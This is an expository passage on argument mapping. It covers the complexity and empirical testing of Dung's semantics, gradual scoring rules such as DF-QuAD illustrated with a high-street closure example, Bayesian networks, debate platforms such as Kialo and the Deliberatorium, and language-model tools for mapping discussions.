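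The sceptical question, whether an argument belongs to every preferred set, lacks that advantage. It asks whether, for every admissible set, there is an admissible set that contains both that set and the argument. Each switch between "for every" and "there is" moves a problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Dunne and Bench-Capon showed in 2002 that the sceptical question is complete for the second level, meaning that it is among the hardest problems at that level. Even a counterexample is hard to confirm, because someone who produces a set without the argument must still show that no larger admissible set contains that set, and on standard assumptions there is no fast general method for this.

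These results describe the worst case. Programmers can translate many argumentation problems into logical formulas and run powerful existing solvers on them. On a framework without loops, every semantics gives the grounded answer, so the fast procedure is enough. Computing the answer for the kind of map people draw by hand takes far less time than drawing it.

### Comparing the verdicts with people's

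Some researchers have tried to choose between semantics by testing how people reason. Rahwan and colleagues approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave them six sets of short arguments. One set begins with the argument that the battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt. The attacking argument is that the battery is new today, so it is working. The defending argument is that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery. Participants rated their confidence in the original conclusion from 1 to 7. The average was 5.9 for the original argument alone, 4.0 with the attacking argument, and 5.2 with both the attacking and defending arguments.

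Confidence moved in the direction Dung's theory predicts, but it recovered less than two-thirds of what it had lost. None of the semantics described above can represent a partial recovery, because they have no verdict between "accept" and "undecided", though systems with graded strengths can. A second study, with 47 people, compared a single defender with two defenders that contradicted each other, as in the Alice example. Confidence recovered about equally in both cases, which Rahwan and colleagues take as support for preferred over grounded semantics. With only about two dozen people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

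Rahwan and colleagues suggest that hearing one objection, even a refuted one, makes people think of others. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen tested this and related explanations in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, recruiting 130 people for each of three experiments. Confidence again recovered only partly, averaging 5.61 before the attack and 5.21 after the defence. If the surprise of a new objection were the cause, showing all three arguments at once should have raised the final rating, but it was 5.12, close to the earlier 5.21. Telling people the relevant general rules in advance raised their ratings both before the attack and after the defence, but the gap remained.

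Another possible explanation is that the participants had a different graph in mind. "The battery is new" and "nobody changed the battery" contradict each other, so a reader could take each to attack the other. In that case, the original argument is no longer sceptically accepted under preferred semantics, and one would expect lower confidence.

Guillaume and colleagues gave 130 students at the University of Luxembourg sets of three to five arguments matching the simple chain, floating reinstatement and the three-argument ring. The students drew arrows to show which arguments attacked which, then marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. They did each task alone, discussed it in groups of three to five, and then gave a final answer alone. Before discussion, they drew 64% of the attacks the researchers intended, and afterwards 80%.

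CF2 correctly predicted 72.4% of the final judgments, preferred semantics 68.0% and grounded semantics 49.2%, where guessing would give 33%. The difference between CF2 and preferred semantics comes entirely from one set of arguments in the ring pattern, which 25 students saw. Of the 50 final judgments on which the two theories disagreed, 28 matched CF2, 6 matched preferred semantics and 16 matched neither. Before the students discussed their answers in groups, the figures were 20, 11 and 19, close to what guessing would produce. The groups were told to seek a consensus, so the 50 final judgments were not independent.

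The ranking changes with more complicated arguments. *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) found that grounded semantics and CF2 best predicted people's judgments. Different participants seem to have followed different rules. According to *SCF2* (2019), which proposes a variant of CF2, 27 people in Cramer and Guillaume's study answered coherently but not in line with grounded semantics, and most of them agreed with CF2 on 11 of the 12 frameworks. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (Polberg and Hunter, 2017) found that people's background knowledge also interferes.

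The most awkward result for mapping is that the students' own diagrams predicted their judgments less well than the graph Guillaume and colleagues had intended. CF2 predicted 63.6% of the students' final judgments when applied to the graph each student had drawn, compared with 72.4% when applied to the intended graph. Some of the drawings may have contained slips, but even so, the students seem to have largely decided which arguments to accept without using their diagrams.

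Even a perfect match with human judgment would not show that a semantics is correct. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues note that people are very poor at reasoning about probabilities, yet nobody gives up probability theory for that reason. They think experiments can show whether people find a theory's concepts natural, but that choosing its rules also requires philosophical argument.

### Changing one arrow

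Once a user has fixed the graph and the semantics, the verdict is exact, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same one. For grounded semantics, the calculation takes very little work. But the verdict is only as reliable as the graph. Guillaume and colleagues note that researchers generally assume a framework contains every relevant argument and attack. No program can confirm that the high street graph does.

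Suppose the planner left out the fact that the trial took place in the two weeks before Christmas, when the shops are always full. Adding this as an attack on Trial reverses all three original verdicts, so the program now rejects Trial, accepts Retail park and rejects Takings. Nothing in the original graph shows that an argument is missing.

A spurious attack does just as much damage. If someone records "The moon is made of cheese" as an attack on Trial, the program gives it the same force as the point about Christmas. Because nothing attacks the claim, the program accepts it, and the case for closure fails. Somebody then has to notice and enter a reply, so under Dung's rule of the last word, a person who adds bad objections faster than others can answer them will win.

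The direction of an attack also affects the result. If Retail park and Trial attack each other, the grounded procedure leaves the whole high-street argument undecided, even though its wording hasn't changed.

As a partial remedy, researchers let users mark some arguments and attacks as uncertain. A program then checks whether the verdict would be the same however those uncertainties were resolved, and identifies which of them are worth investigating. This would help a councillor who wasn't sure whether the trial had run before Christmas, but only if someone had put that question on the map.

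## Putting numbers on arguments

Dung's theory suits objections that defeat their target outright, but many of the arguments about the high street don't do that. Suppose a resident adds that closure will lengthen bus journeys. This doesn't conflict with the claim that takings will rise. Both may be true, and the council has to decide how much each one matters. Dung's grounded procedure would leave the cases for and against closure undecided. If the council ranked them to break the tie, the lower-ranked case would have no effect on the result, even if it was almost as strong as the other.

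One remedy is to give every argument a strength and compute how much other arguments raise it by supporting the argument or lower it by attacking the argument. Another is to model the uncertain facts behind the argument and calculate with probabilities.

### The DF-QuAD rule

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, consists of arguments, attacks, supports, and a base score for each argument. The base score, a number from 0 to 1, represents the argument's strength before its supporters and attackers are counted. Because the framework includes support, an "argument" can again be a single claim, as on a map. A rule then turns the base scores into final strengths.

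One common rule is DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*. They designed it to grade the options in IBIS records. The rule first combines the strengths of an argument's supporters into a single number, S, and the strengths of its attackers into another, A. Both use the same formula:

combined strength of v1, …, vn = 1 − (1 − v1) × … × (1 − vn)

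With no supporters or no attackers, the combined strength is 0. Two supporters at 0.5 combine to 0.75, and the total never exceeds 1 however many there are. The second step adjusts the base score, b:

if S is greater than A: final strength = b + (1 − b) × (S − A)
otherwise: final strength = b − b × (A − S)

Net support therefore closes part of the gap between the base score and 1, and net attack removes part of the base score.

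For the high street, take base scores of 0.5 for the conclusion, 0.6 for the claim about takings, 0.7 for the retail-park objection and 0.8 for the trial result. The calculation starts with the trial, which nothing attacks or supports:

- Trial: 0.8
- Retail park: 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.14
- Takings: 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.516
- Conclusion: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.516 = 0.758

The conclusion ends at about 0.76. It would have been 0.80 if nobody had raised the retail park, and 0.59 if nobody had answered with the trial. The answer restores four-fifths of what the objection took away, whereas in Dung's theory it restores everything. Rahwan and colleagues also found partial recovery in people, though it was somewhat smaller.

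Graded strengths also reduce the effect of a single new arrow. In Dung's framework, the news that the trial took place just before Christmas reversed every verdict. Here, with a base score of 0.9, it lowers the conclusion's strength from 0.76 to 0.61. If someone gives "The moon is made of cheese" a base score of 0, it has no effect as an attack on the trial. Accept-or-reject verdicts are a special case. Rago and colleagues note that on a graph with no loops and no supports, setting every base score to 1 gives each argument in the grounded set a strength of 1 and all the others a strength of 0.

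The "DF" in DF-QuAD stands for "discontinuity-free", a reference to the sudden jumps in strength that an earlier rule, QuAD, can produce. In one example, designers are choosing how to control the ventilation in a dining room, and the option of letting users control it has a strength of 0.95. Someone then adds a minor drawback, with a base score of 0.2, that careless users may cause losses. This lowers the option's strength to 0.675 under QuAD but only to 0.85 under DF-QuAD. Even a drawback with almost no strength would have lowered QuAD's figure to about 0.73, because QuAD switches to an average as soon as an option has both supporters and attackers. Rago and colleagues think that such jumps may be acceptable in some settings.

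### Counting one reason twice

Now suppose the planner adds another box in support of closure: "Shops will earn more once the cars are gone." This is the takings claim in other words, so it gets the same base score of 0.6 and faces the same objection about the retail park. Its final strength is also 0.516. The two supporters combine to

1 − (1 − 0.516) × (1 − 0.516) = 0.766

and the conclusion rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.766 = 0.88. A third wording would take it to 0.94. Nobody has counted another shopper or opened another till.

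The arithmetic would be reasonable if the second box held a separate reason of the same strength, such as cleaner air. The combining formula calculates the chance that at least one of several independent events happens, so it counts every supporting box as a separate source of support. A program given only boxes, links and scores can't distinguish a new reason from a restated one.

Real debates contain many arguments that are nearly the same. In *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments*, Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues give an example from a debate about immortality on the website Argüman. One user wrote that nobody has ever lived to 150, so we shouldn't expect to without dramatic medical discoveries. Another wrote that everyone in history has died, and that the people now alive are few by comparison. The two arguments share most of their reasoning, but merging them would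 be a mistake, because a third user's reply challenges a point that only one of them makes. Amgoud and colleagues also worry about sockpuppets, false accounts that let one person post the same argument several times.

*A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity* (Amgoud and David, 2021) proposes a principle called "redundancy freeness", which requires a rule to ignore an attacker that adds nothing to stronger ones. An example shows how this could work. Three arguments for lowering taxes attack the same claim, appealing to better living standards, a better quality of life, and better healthcare with social justice. A simple rule that counts all three at full strength gives the claim a strength of 0.25. If the second merely restates the first, and the third overlaps with them by half, the arguments' adjusted strengths are 1, 0 and 0.5, and the claim's strength rises to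 0.4. However, the method needs a similarity score for each pair of arguments, so somebody has to read the arguments and score them or trust a program to do so.

A cruder defence is to count only the strongest argument on each side. Oren and Yun (2025), in *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation*, describe such a rule for attackers. If the rule also covered supporters, the reworded takings claim would be harmless, but cleaner air, as a second reason, would count only if it was stronger than the first.

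### Principles and rival rules

Researchers judge these rules against lists of properties that a sensible rule should have. *Aggregative Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Munro, Bloch and Lesot, 2026) sets out twelve proposed by Leila Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim. For example, an argument with no attackers or supporters should keep its base score, and an argument with a final strength of 0 should not affect others. An extra attacker should never make an argument stronger, and an extra supporter should never make it weaker. *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?* (Baroni, Rago and Toni, 2018) showed that two general principles, balance and monotonicity, imply the many properties in the literature. Balance means, roughly, that an argument can end above its base score only if its supporters outweigh its attackers, and below it only if its attackers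 outweigh its supporters.

These principles do not prevent double counting, and the strict form of monotonicity requires it. Under that form, any additional supporter with nonzero strength must raise the strength of a conclusion that is still below 1. A reworded takings claim is an additional supporter, so a rule that ignored it would violate the principle.

DF-QuAD fails some of the twelve properties, including "resilience", which requires that an argument with a base score strictly between 0 and 1 never end at 0 or 1. A single attacker with a strength of 1 reduces an unsupported argument to 0. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation* (2018) adds that once one attacker has a strength of 1, the other attackers become irrelevant.

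Two popular rivals avoid this by adding strengths up. Let x be the total strength of the supporters minus the total strength of the attackers. The Euler-based rule gives a final strength of

1 − (1 − b²) / (1 + b × e^x)

The quadratic energy rule takes x, the total strength of the supporters minus that of the attackers, and computes x² / (1 + x²). It then moves the base score by that share of the distance to 1 if x is positive, or to 0 if x is negative. Munro and colleagues point out that when strengths are summed, six supporters at 0.2 total 1.2 and so outweigh one at full strength. Under DF-QuAD, the six combine to only 0.74. Whether many weak points should outweigh one strong point depends on the subject, and Doder, Amgoud and Vesic, in *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation*, treat this trade-off as something the user should set.

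On the high street, the three rules give these strengths for the conclusion:

| Rule | One takings claim | With the reworded copy |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Euler-based | 0.59 | 0.69 |

If the council closed streets only when the case scored at least 0.7, this street would close under DF-QuAD, stay open under the Euler-based rule, and close under quadratic energy only if the planner had repeated herself. All three methods give the takings claim a final score of about 0.5. They differ mainly in how much a supporting claim of that strength raises the conclusion's score.

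Munro and colleagues applied 515 rules to one graph of 23 arguments, and the strength of its central argument ranged all the way from 0 to 1. This spread overstates the practical disagreement, because they generated nearly all the rules by mixing standard formulas, and the three established rules gave 0.49, 0.49 and 0.50. Those three agreed because the graph's attackers and supporters almost cancelled out, so each rule left the central argument near its base score. The choice of rule does matter for the high-street map, where attackers and supporters are not balanced.

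### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents each uncertain fact as a variable, and an arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it directly. Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, explain that every variable has a probability table. A variable with no incoming arrows needs a single probability. If a variable has incoming arrows, the variables they come from are its "parents", and it needs a conditional probability table with one entry for each combination of values the parents can take.

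Consider a councillor who wants to know whether shoppers tolerate closure. She starts at 50%. The trial found that visits held up, but that could also happen because the trial ran before Christmas, which she thinks is 20% likely. The table for visits might be:

| Do shoppers tolerate closure? | Was the trial before Christmas? | Probability that visits hold up |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
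| No | Yes | 0.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

Averaged over the two possible dates, visits hold up with a probability of 0.82 if shoppers tolerate closure (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) and 0.32 if they don't. Since she began at even odds, the trial result raises her probability to

0.82 / (0.82 + 0.32) = 72%

Then she learns that the trial did run before Christmas. Only the bottom two rows now apply, and the probability falls to

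0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

This pattern is called explaining away. The date isn't direct evidence about shoppers' tolerance, but it accounts for the busy shops, so they are no longer much evidence for anything else. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, give the example of a wet lawn, which makes both rain and a sprinkler more likely. Once we learn that it rained, the probability of the sprinkler should drop back to where it started. They report experiments in which people had trouble making this adjustment. The network makes it automatically from the table, whereas in a QBAF somebody has to draw the Christmas point as an attack and choose how strong it is.

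The network can also avoid counting a reworded reason twice. "Takings will rise" and "shops will earn more" describe the same fact, so they are one variable. Evidence that only looks new is harder to handle. Suppose the local paper also reports that visits held up, using the council's figure. An arrow then runs from the trial result to the article. Once the councillor knows the result, the article adds no information, so her probability stays at 72% until she learns about Christmas.

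If she instead treats the article as separate evidence of the same quality, she counts the trial twice:

0.82² / (0.82² + 0.32²) = 87%

The jump from 72% to 87% is close to the QBAF's jump from 0.76 to 0.88 and has the same cause. The network prevents it by requiring her to state what the article depends on. But if she doesn't know where the paper got its figure and draws the wrong arrow, the software will return 87% without warning.

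Many cases fall between a copy and an independent source. Korb and colleagues mention a second medical test of the same type as the first, where the same cause may produce errors in both. How much the second result adds depends on how often that happens. A conditional probability table can express any degree of overlap, if the person filling it in knows how large the overlap is.

This takes more numbers than a QBAF needs. The four variables in the councillor's network require eight probabilities: one each for shoppers and Christmas, four for visits and two for the article. A QBAF with four claims requires only four base scores. A yes-or-no variable with n yes-or-no parents needs 2^n probabilities, so adding the weather, a bus strike and a rival town's sale as influences on visits would raise the number for visits from 4 to 32. If nearly every item on the Diablo Canyon map became a variable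 with three parents, the map would need nearly 47,000 probabilities.

Modellers can save work by assuming that causes act independently. In an example from Cruz and colleagues, traffic alone delays a journey 90% of the time, rain alone delays it 60% of the time, and nothing else causes delays. If traffic and rain act independently, the chance of a delay when both are present is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 96%, so modellers don't have to estimate it. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, drivers slow down so much in the rain that traffic no longer makes any difference.

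### Where the numbers come from

The base scores in the high-street example are invented, and their meaning varies between real systems. According to Munro and colleagues, some researchers derive them from users' votes, and others treat them as trust in whoever made the argument. ArgLLM-App, a program that builds QBAFs with a language model, prompts the model for them (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026). Users can change the scores with a slider and choose among DF-QuAD, the Euler-based rule and quadratic energy.

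Oren and Yun note that people struggle to give exact values for these numbers and often confuse an argument's base score with its final strength. For example, a planner counts the same objection twice if she rates the takings claim low because of the retail park and then also draws the retail park as an attack on it. Oren and Yun suggest that users give a range for each final strength and let a program test whether any set of base scores could produce strengths within all the ranges. Under one rule they study, an argument whose attacker has a strength of at least 0.8 cannot exceed 0.56, so a user who wants it at 0.7 has to revise something. The test can't detect judgments that are wrong but consistent with each other.

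The starting scores can matter more than the arguments. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested a method that predicts the outcomes of debates and similar disputes. It takes one model's estimate of the answer as the conclusion's base score, then uses DF-QuAD to adjust that score for arguments written by another model. The method was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the first model without any arguments. Its accuracy fell when Han and colleagues replaced the first model's estimate with a neutral 0.5.

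Someone who wants a particular answer can also work backwards to the scores that would produce it. In the ventilation example, Rago and colleagues calculate that user control ties with the rival option if the drawback has a base score of 0.05, and falls behind if the score is any higher. They present this kind of calculation as useful for designers, but warn that it is undesirable where manipulation could be a problem.

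Probabilities have an advantage over base scores because experience can correct them. If a forecaster gives many claims a probability of 70%, about 70% of them should turn out to be true. The 0.76 for "the city should close the high street" can't be tested this way, because no later event will show that the city should have closed it. A Bayesian network avoids the problem by dealing only with factual claims. It can estimate whether takings will rise, but the council still has to decide whether higher takings would justify slower buses.

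Korb and colleagues say that probabilities can come from data, such as the known error rates of a medical test, or from experts where data are scarce. Experts disagree, so researchers have devised several procedures for questioning them and combining their answers. When Korb and colleagues tested BARD, their system for building Bayesian networks in groups, they avoided this problem by stating the probabilities in the test problems. They compare a Bayesian network to a calculator, which combines numbers reliably if the user enters the right ones, and they acknowledge that the network doesn't correct overconfident inputs.

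A shopkeeper who opposes closure could accept every box and arrow on the planner's map. Suppose he gives the conclusion a base score of 0.2, the takings claim 0.4, the retail park 0.9 and the trial 0.5. DF-QuAD then scores the case for closure at 0.38, half the planner's 0.76. Both calculations are correct. To choose between them, the council would have to find out how well the trial was run and where the drivers went.

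## Online debate sites and how they score claims

The planner and the shopkeeper disagreed about how strong each box on the map was. They could put the argument on a debate site, where other people could add to it and score it. The best-known site is Kialo, which opened to the public in 2017. In *Socratrees*, Jeuris (2018) judged it probably the most popular argument tool at the time. Kialo.com hosts public debates, and Kialo Edu, a separate version for schools, hosts private ones.

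*Revolutionizing Teaching and Research with a Structured Debate Platform* (Chaudoin, Shapiro and Tingley, 2017) describes the basic design. A discussion starts from a thesis. Users add pros and cons beneath it, then pros and cons beneath those, to any depth.

### One objection on Kialo

Suppose the planner starts a discussion with the thesis "The city should close the high street to cars" and enters the claims from her map. The shopkeeper opens the claim about the trial closure and adds, as a con, that the trial took place in the two weeks before Christmas.

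As he types, the program lists the existing claims with the most similar text. Kialo Edu's *Avoiding Duplicate Claims* asks users to reuse one of these if it makes the same point. The list will catch a claim pasted in twice, but it could easily miss "Shops will earn more once the cars are gone" as a copy of "Closure will raise shop takings", because the two share hardly any words. This same pair raised the case for closure from 0.76 to 0.88 under DF-QuAD. Kialo Edu warns that the list is incomplete and tells users to look around the discussion themselves.

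Users can link a point made elsewhere in the discussion to a new place. Jeuris found that hardly anyone did. He argues that people can reuse a claim only if it makes sense outside its original context. "The trial ran before Christmas" doesn't, because a reader who saw it elsewhere wouldn't know which trial.

If the shopkeeper is only a "suggester", only he and the discussion's owner and admins can see his con until the owner or an admin accepts it, according to Kialo Edu's *Suggesting Claims*. Uninvited users of the public site started out under the same rule, according to Kialo's account on the forum LessWrong (username kialo). So the planner, who owns the discussion, decides whether readers see the best objection to her own evidence.

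Once a claim is accepted, editors can mark it for review. Kialo Edu's *Marking a Claim for Review* lists eight marks: unsupported, not a claim, unclear, vulgar or abusive, duplicate, unrelated, more than one claim, and move elsewhere. None of them means "false"; the closest is "unsupported", for a claim that has neither a suitable source nor any pros beneath it. A clear, well-placed false claim with a respectable-looking source would not qualify for any of these marks, so other users would have to write a con against it or vote it down.

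Kialo's tree also has no way to join co-premises. Users would have to enter the planner's unstated premise, that the city should do what raises takings, as a separate pro, where it would look like an independent reason for closure. Someone who rejects that premise would probably write a con under the takings claim, next to the retail-park objection. But the retail-park objection is that takings won't rise, while the new one is that it doesn't matter if they do.

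### What a vote on impact measures

Each claim has a meter with four bars. If the owner has switched voting on, users click the meter and rate the claim's impact from 0 to 4. A gauge below the meter fills as people vote and looks full at ten votes. Kialo Edu's *About Voting* defines impact as veracity plus relevance to the claim directly above.

Literally adding truth and relevance would give odd results. If each were worth up to two points, "Water boils at 100 degrees at sea level" would score 2 out of 4 when posted beneath the claim about the trial, because it is true but irrelevant. But the same help page says that claims like this have little impact, which fits multiplication better than addition. Voters do neither calculation, because they pick a single number.

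That single number doesn't show why a claim scored badly. If the Christmas point averages 1, voters may doubt that the trial ran in December, or they may accept the date and think it made no difference. A councillor would need the council's calendar to check the date and visitor counts from other Decembers to check whether it mattered. The average can also hide a split between voters, since ten votes of 2 give the same result as five votes of 4 and five of 0. Kialo lets readers switch between perspectives to see how different people voted, which helps reveal a split but doesn't explain the votes.

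Users vote on one link at a time, and they vote separately on whether the thesis is true. A discussion can therefore end up with strong pros, weak cons and a thesis that most voters reject. Kialo Edu's *Guided Voting* describes a mode that checks for a smaller inconsistency of this kind within one person's votes. If a voter gives a high rating to both a claim and a con beneath it, the program prompts the voter to review them. This would catch some careless voting, but the two ratings can be compatible. For example, a resident might think longer bus journeys are a serious drawback and still want the street closed.

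Using these votes as base scores in a rule like DF-QuAD could count objections twice, because voters who have read the Christmas point will already have rated the trial lower.

Voting's main strength as a check on claims is speed. Rating a claim takes a few seconds because the voter doesn't have to find out anything, while running a trial closure or finding out when one took place takes far longer.

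The score is only partly independent. The planner doesn't set it, but people choose whether to vote, so ten members of a shopkeepers' association could fill the gauge before anyone else arrives. By default, users can also see how others have voted. Kialo Edu warns that students may vote with the crowd, or vote more strongly than they otherwise would to balance votes they disagree with, and it lets admins hide the votes to prevent this. Hiding them stops people from copying each other but doesn't change who votes. Chaudoin and colleagues suggest that researchers could use Kialo to study such bandwagon and contrarian behaviour.

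The vote measures how convincing people find a claim, so it fails as a check on correctness. Kialo Edu's definition of veracity treats "persuasive" and "truthful" as alternatives. No later step compares the score with the facts. Even if the council's records showed that the trial ran in May, the claim about Christmas would keep its rating until enough voters came back to change it.

### Three other designs

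Debategraph, which the former Australian minister Peter Baldwin and David Price founded in 2008, arranges a debate as a graph instead of a tree, so one box can belong to two debates. The trial result, for example, might bear on both closing the high street and what the council should charge for parking, and a correction to it would appear in both debates. The full graph soon becomes unreadable, so Debategraph shows one item at a time with its immediate neighbours, and the reader moves from item to item. Jeuris notes that surprisingly few argument tools worked this way.

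Argüman, which a mostly Turkish group of developers started in 2014, had users begin each premise with "because", "but" or "however". A branch reads almost like speech: the city should close the high street, because closure will raise shop takings, but drivers will shop at the retail park instead. The site displayed the whole debate as one tree, which could become very dense. Users could also flag an argument as a fallacy. This comes closer to judging the reasoning than any of Kialo's eight marks, though each flag recorded only one user's opinion.

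The strictest of the four was the Deliberatorium, which Mark Klein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology first described as the "Collaboratorium". Klein (2007), in *The MIT Collaboratorium*, proposed it as a way for large groups to deliberate about complex problems. It uses the IBIS layout of questions, ideas and arguments. Each post can make only one point, and its author must put it in the right place on the map. Other users can view, rate or edit the post only after a moderator certifies it.

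"Certified" here means the post is in the right form and the right place. In the system's largest trial, moderators could move a post or relabel a pro as a con, and they wrote to the author about anything more complicated. They had instructions to stay out of the content, so a certified post could still be wrong.

### The trial in the Italian Democratic Party

Klein and researchers from the University of Naples ran the first field test in December 2007, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Way to Collaborate*. In a bigger test in 2012, supporters of the Italian Democratic Party discussed how to reform the country's electoral law. In *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation*, Klein, Spada and Calabretta call this test the first evaluation of large-scale argument mapping to include a systematic comparison with a web forum.

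Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015) gives the fullest account of the numbers. The researchers randomly divided 640 people into four groups of 160, balanced for characteristics such as age and education. For three weeks, two groups used an ordinary forum and two used the Deliberatorium, with similar screens and the same three questions. In all, 373 people logged in at least once and 194 posted. Those who posted were 30% of those enrolled and just over half of those who logged in, a high rate for an online discussion. The researchers attributed this to a controversial topic, media coverage and novelty.

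The forum needed very little moderation, but the researchers had to turn its posts into a map themselves before they could compare the arguments in the two formats.

| | Forum | Deliberatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 290 | 78 |
| Hours of moderation | 3 | 42 |
| Hours of mapping afterwards | 160 | None |
| Total hours | 163 | 42 |
| Hours per idea | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The Deliberatorium and the forum took almost the same time per idea, a little over half an hour. Participedia presents the difference in total time as a large saving for the Deliberatorium, but the forum also produced nearly four times as many ideas. The Deliberatorium did better on arguments. The forum had less than half as many arguments per idea, so each mapped argument from the forum took more than twice as long to obtain.

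That ratio doesn't show that the Deliberatorium made people argue more. The forum had so many more ideas that it could have produced less than half as many arguments per idea and still nearly twice as many arguments in total. The researchers concluded that mapping suits debates with hundreds of participants, where ideas come easily and argument is hard to sustain, and that it may not suit a small group brainstorming.

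Reports of the trial differ on whether the map format discouraged people. Spada, Klein and colleagues, in *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms*, found no significant effect on how active people were or how long they stayed. Quinto (2018), in *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate*, reports that the forum produced more activity and more ideas, and that its users had a higher opinion of the collaboration. The map's users were less prone to self-referential arguments, and the format encouraged people to view and rate each other's posts. The 2018 article probably deserves more weight, since the researchers were still processing the data when they first reported on the trial.

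Most of the 42 hours of moderation went into the first week, so a longer debate might have needed less moderation per post. But the participants all supported one party and knew they were in a research project, and a debate with hostile participants could take far more work. The trial couldn't test whether either format led people to a better electoral law, because there was no known right answer to compare their proposals with. The participants voted at the end, but the vote did not bind the party.

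Jeuris ran a smaller trial of Socratrees, his own debate site, which asks users to learn only three concepts: statements, support and opposition. Over six weeks, 18 people posted 128 statements. Most learned to contribute effectively with little guidance, although he still found contributing to be a complex task. His replies to their statements helped keep the debates going, and a busy public site could not rely on such replies.

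### The sites in 2026

Kialo has grown mainly in schools. As of March 2026, Kialo Edu's *Making the classroom a more thoughtful place* listed 5 million arguments, 200,000 classroom discussions and 48 languages. If all the arguments came from those discussions, each discussion would average about 25, or roughly one per pupil in a class. Motivated groups can produce far more. Chaudoin and colleagues describe a seminar where 15 students took a week to write 122 claims about whether development aid harms international security.

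Over a million educators and students use Kialo, according to its 2025 entry in a conference listing by OLC, an association for online learning. Kialo Edu's *What Kialo has been up to in 2025 (so far)* (2025) announced that Austria's whole school system had installed Kialo as a standard part of Moodle, its online learning platform. These reports show wide distribution, but not how many teachers used Kialo again after trying it once.

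The move into schools also changes whom the tool helps. Classroom discussions are private and mainly give students practice, so they don't help a councillor who wants to know whether the case for closing the high street is sound. Accordingly, Kialo Edu supports its case with studies of how mapping courses affect students' critical thinking, though nearly all of these studies predate the product. It also commissioned Johns Hopkins University to evaluate how useful and usable its interface is for teaching.

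Argüman's public site had gone offline by 2023, but its code is still free to reuse. Debategraph's best-known users, including the White House, the British Foreign Office and CNN, started using it in 2009 and 2010. It is less clear whether the Deliberatorium is still active. Klein's own page still linked to it in May 2026 and mentioned thousands of users at organisations including Intel and the US Bureau of Land Management. However, the newest publications on the page date from 2017, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Deliberatorium* (2021) lists the project as inactive.

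### Letting a model place the claims

The 160 hours of mapping were the strongest practical argument for the Deliberatorium. If somebody had to sort the posts eventually, the users might as well do it as they wrote. The argument is much weaker now that a language model can draft a map in minutes. The party's supporters could write in an ordinary forum, with three hours of moderation, and leave the sorting to a program.

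*Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) identifies 23 free or non-profit tools that already use language technology to support or evaluate online discussion. In one experiment it surveys, an assistant built on GPT-3, a model now several generations old, suggested politer wordings to people discussing gun control in pairs. The conversations improved and participants felt better understood. A current model would presumably suggest better wordings, but making a false claim more polite does not correct it.

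BCause, from the Open University in Britain, is closer to the debate sites. It uses the IBIS layout but lets people reply to each other directly, as in a chat. Before arguing for or against a position, a user moves a slider to show how much she agrees with it. On a "reflection card", she also rates how trustworthy the position's information is and predicts how much the group will agree, then sees her answers beside the group's average.

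In *BCause*, Anastasiou and De Liddo (2023) tested four versions on 216 paid participants in groups of 18. The first was a plain chronological chat with "like" and "thank you" buttons. The second added the IBIS layout, the third added the slider and cards, and the fourth added direct replies. Afterwards, participants answered 20 questions about how engaging the discussion was and how well they could make sense of it. Their answers did not differ significantly between the versions.

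Anastasiou and De Liddo take this as a sign that the extra structure did not overload people. The evidence is weak, because each version had only 54 participants and the statistical threshold was strict. Participants also had to make at least two contributions to complete the task, so the test couldn't show whether people would choose to post or come back.

The versions did differ in who interacted with whom. The average number of connections rose from 2.7 in the plain chat to 3.4 with the IBIS layout and 4.3 in the full version. Only one of the three chat groups formed a single connected network, while all three groups with the basic IBIS layout did. Anastasiou and De Liddo conclude that structure makes discussion more cohesive and less polarised. But an argument in the IBIS layout must be attached to someone's position, and if that counts as an interaction, the layout itself creates some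 of the connections. They inferred the drop in polarisation from the shape of these networks and did not measure whether participants' opinions had moved closer together.

That test involved no language model. According to *Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and Bhatia, 2026), Anastasiou and De Liddo have since used models to turn meeting transcripts into simplified IBIS maps for BCause. *Guided Sensemaking* proposes giving models a larger role. On its platform, users write ordinary prose and three AI agents work with the text. The Reflector draws a personal map of the draft. The Socratic Guide asks questions about gaps in it, sometimes with a reference. When the user submits the text, the Curator adds its claims to a map that the whole group shares.

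In their classroom example, a student writes that collaborative documents can be very confusing, especially large spreadsheets. The Socratic Guide asks whether the trouble comes from collaborating or from spreadsheets. The student cannot reply in a chat, so she can only revise her text or ignore the question, and she decides what to submit. The agent could ask the planner the same kind of question, because the shops may have been busy due to the closure or due to Christmas, but only if something in the draft prompted it to ask about the date.

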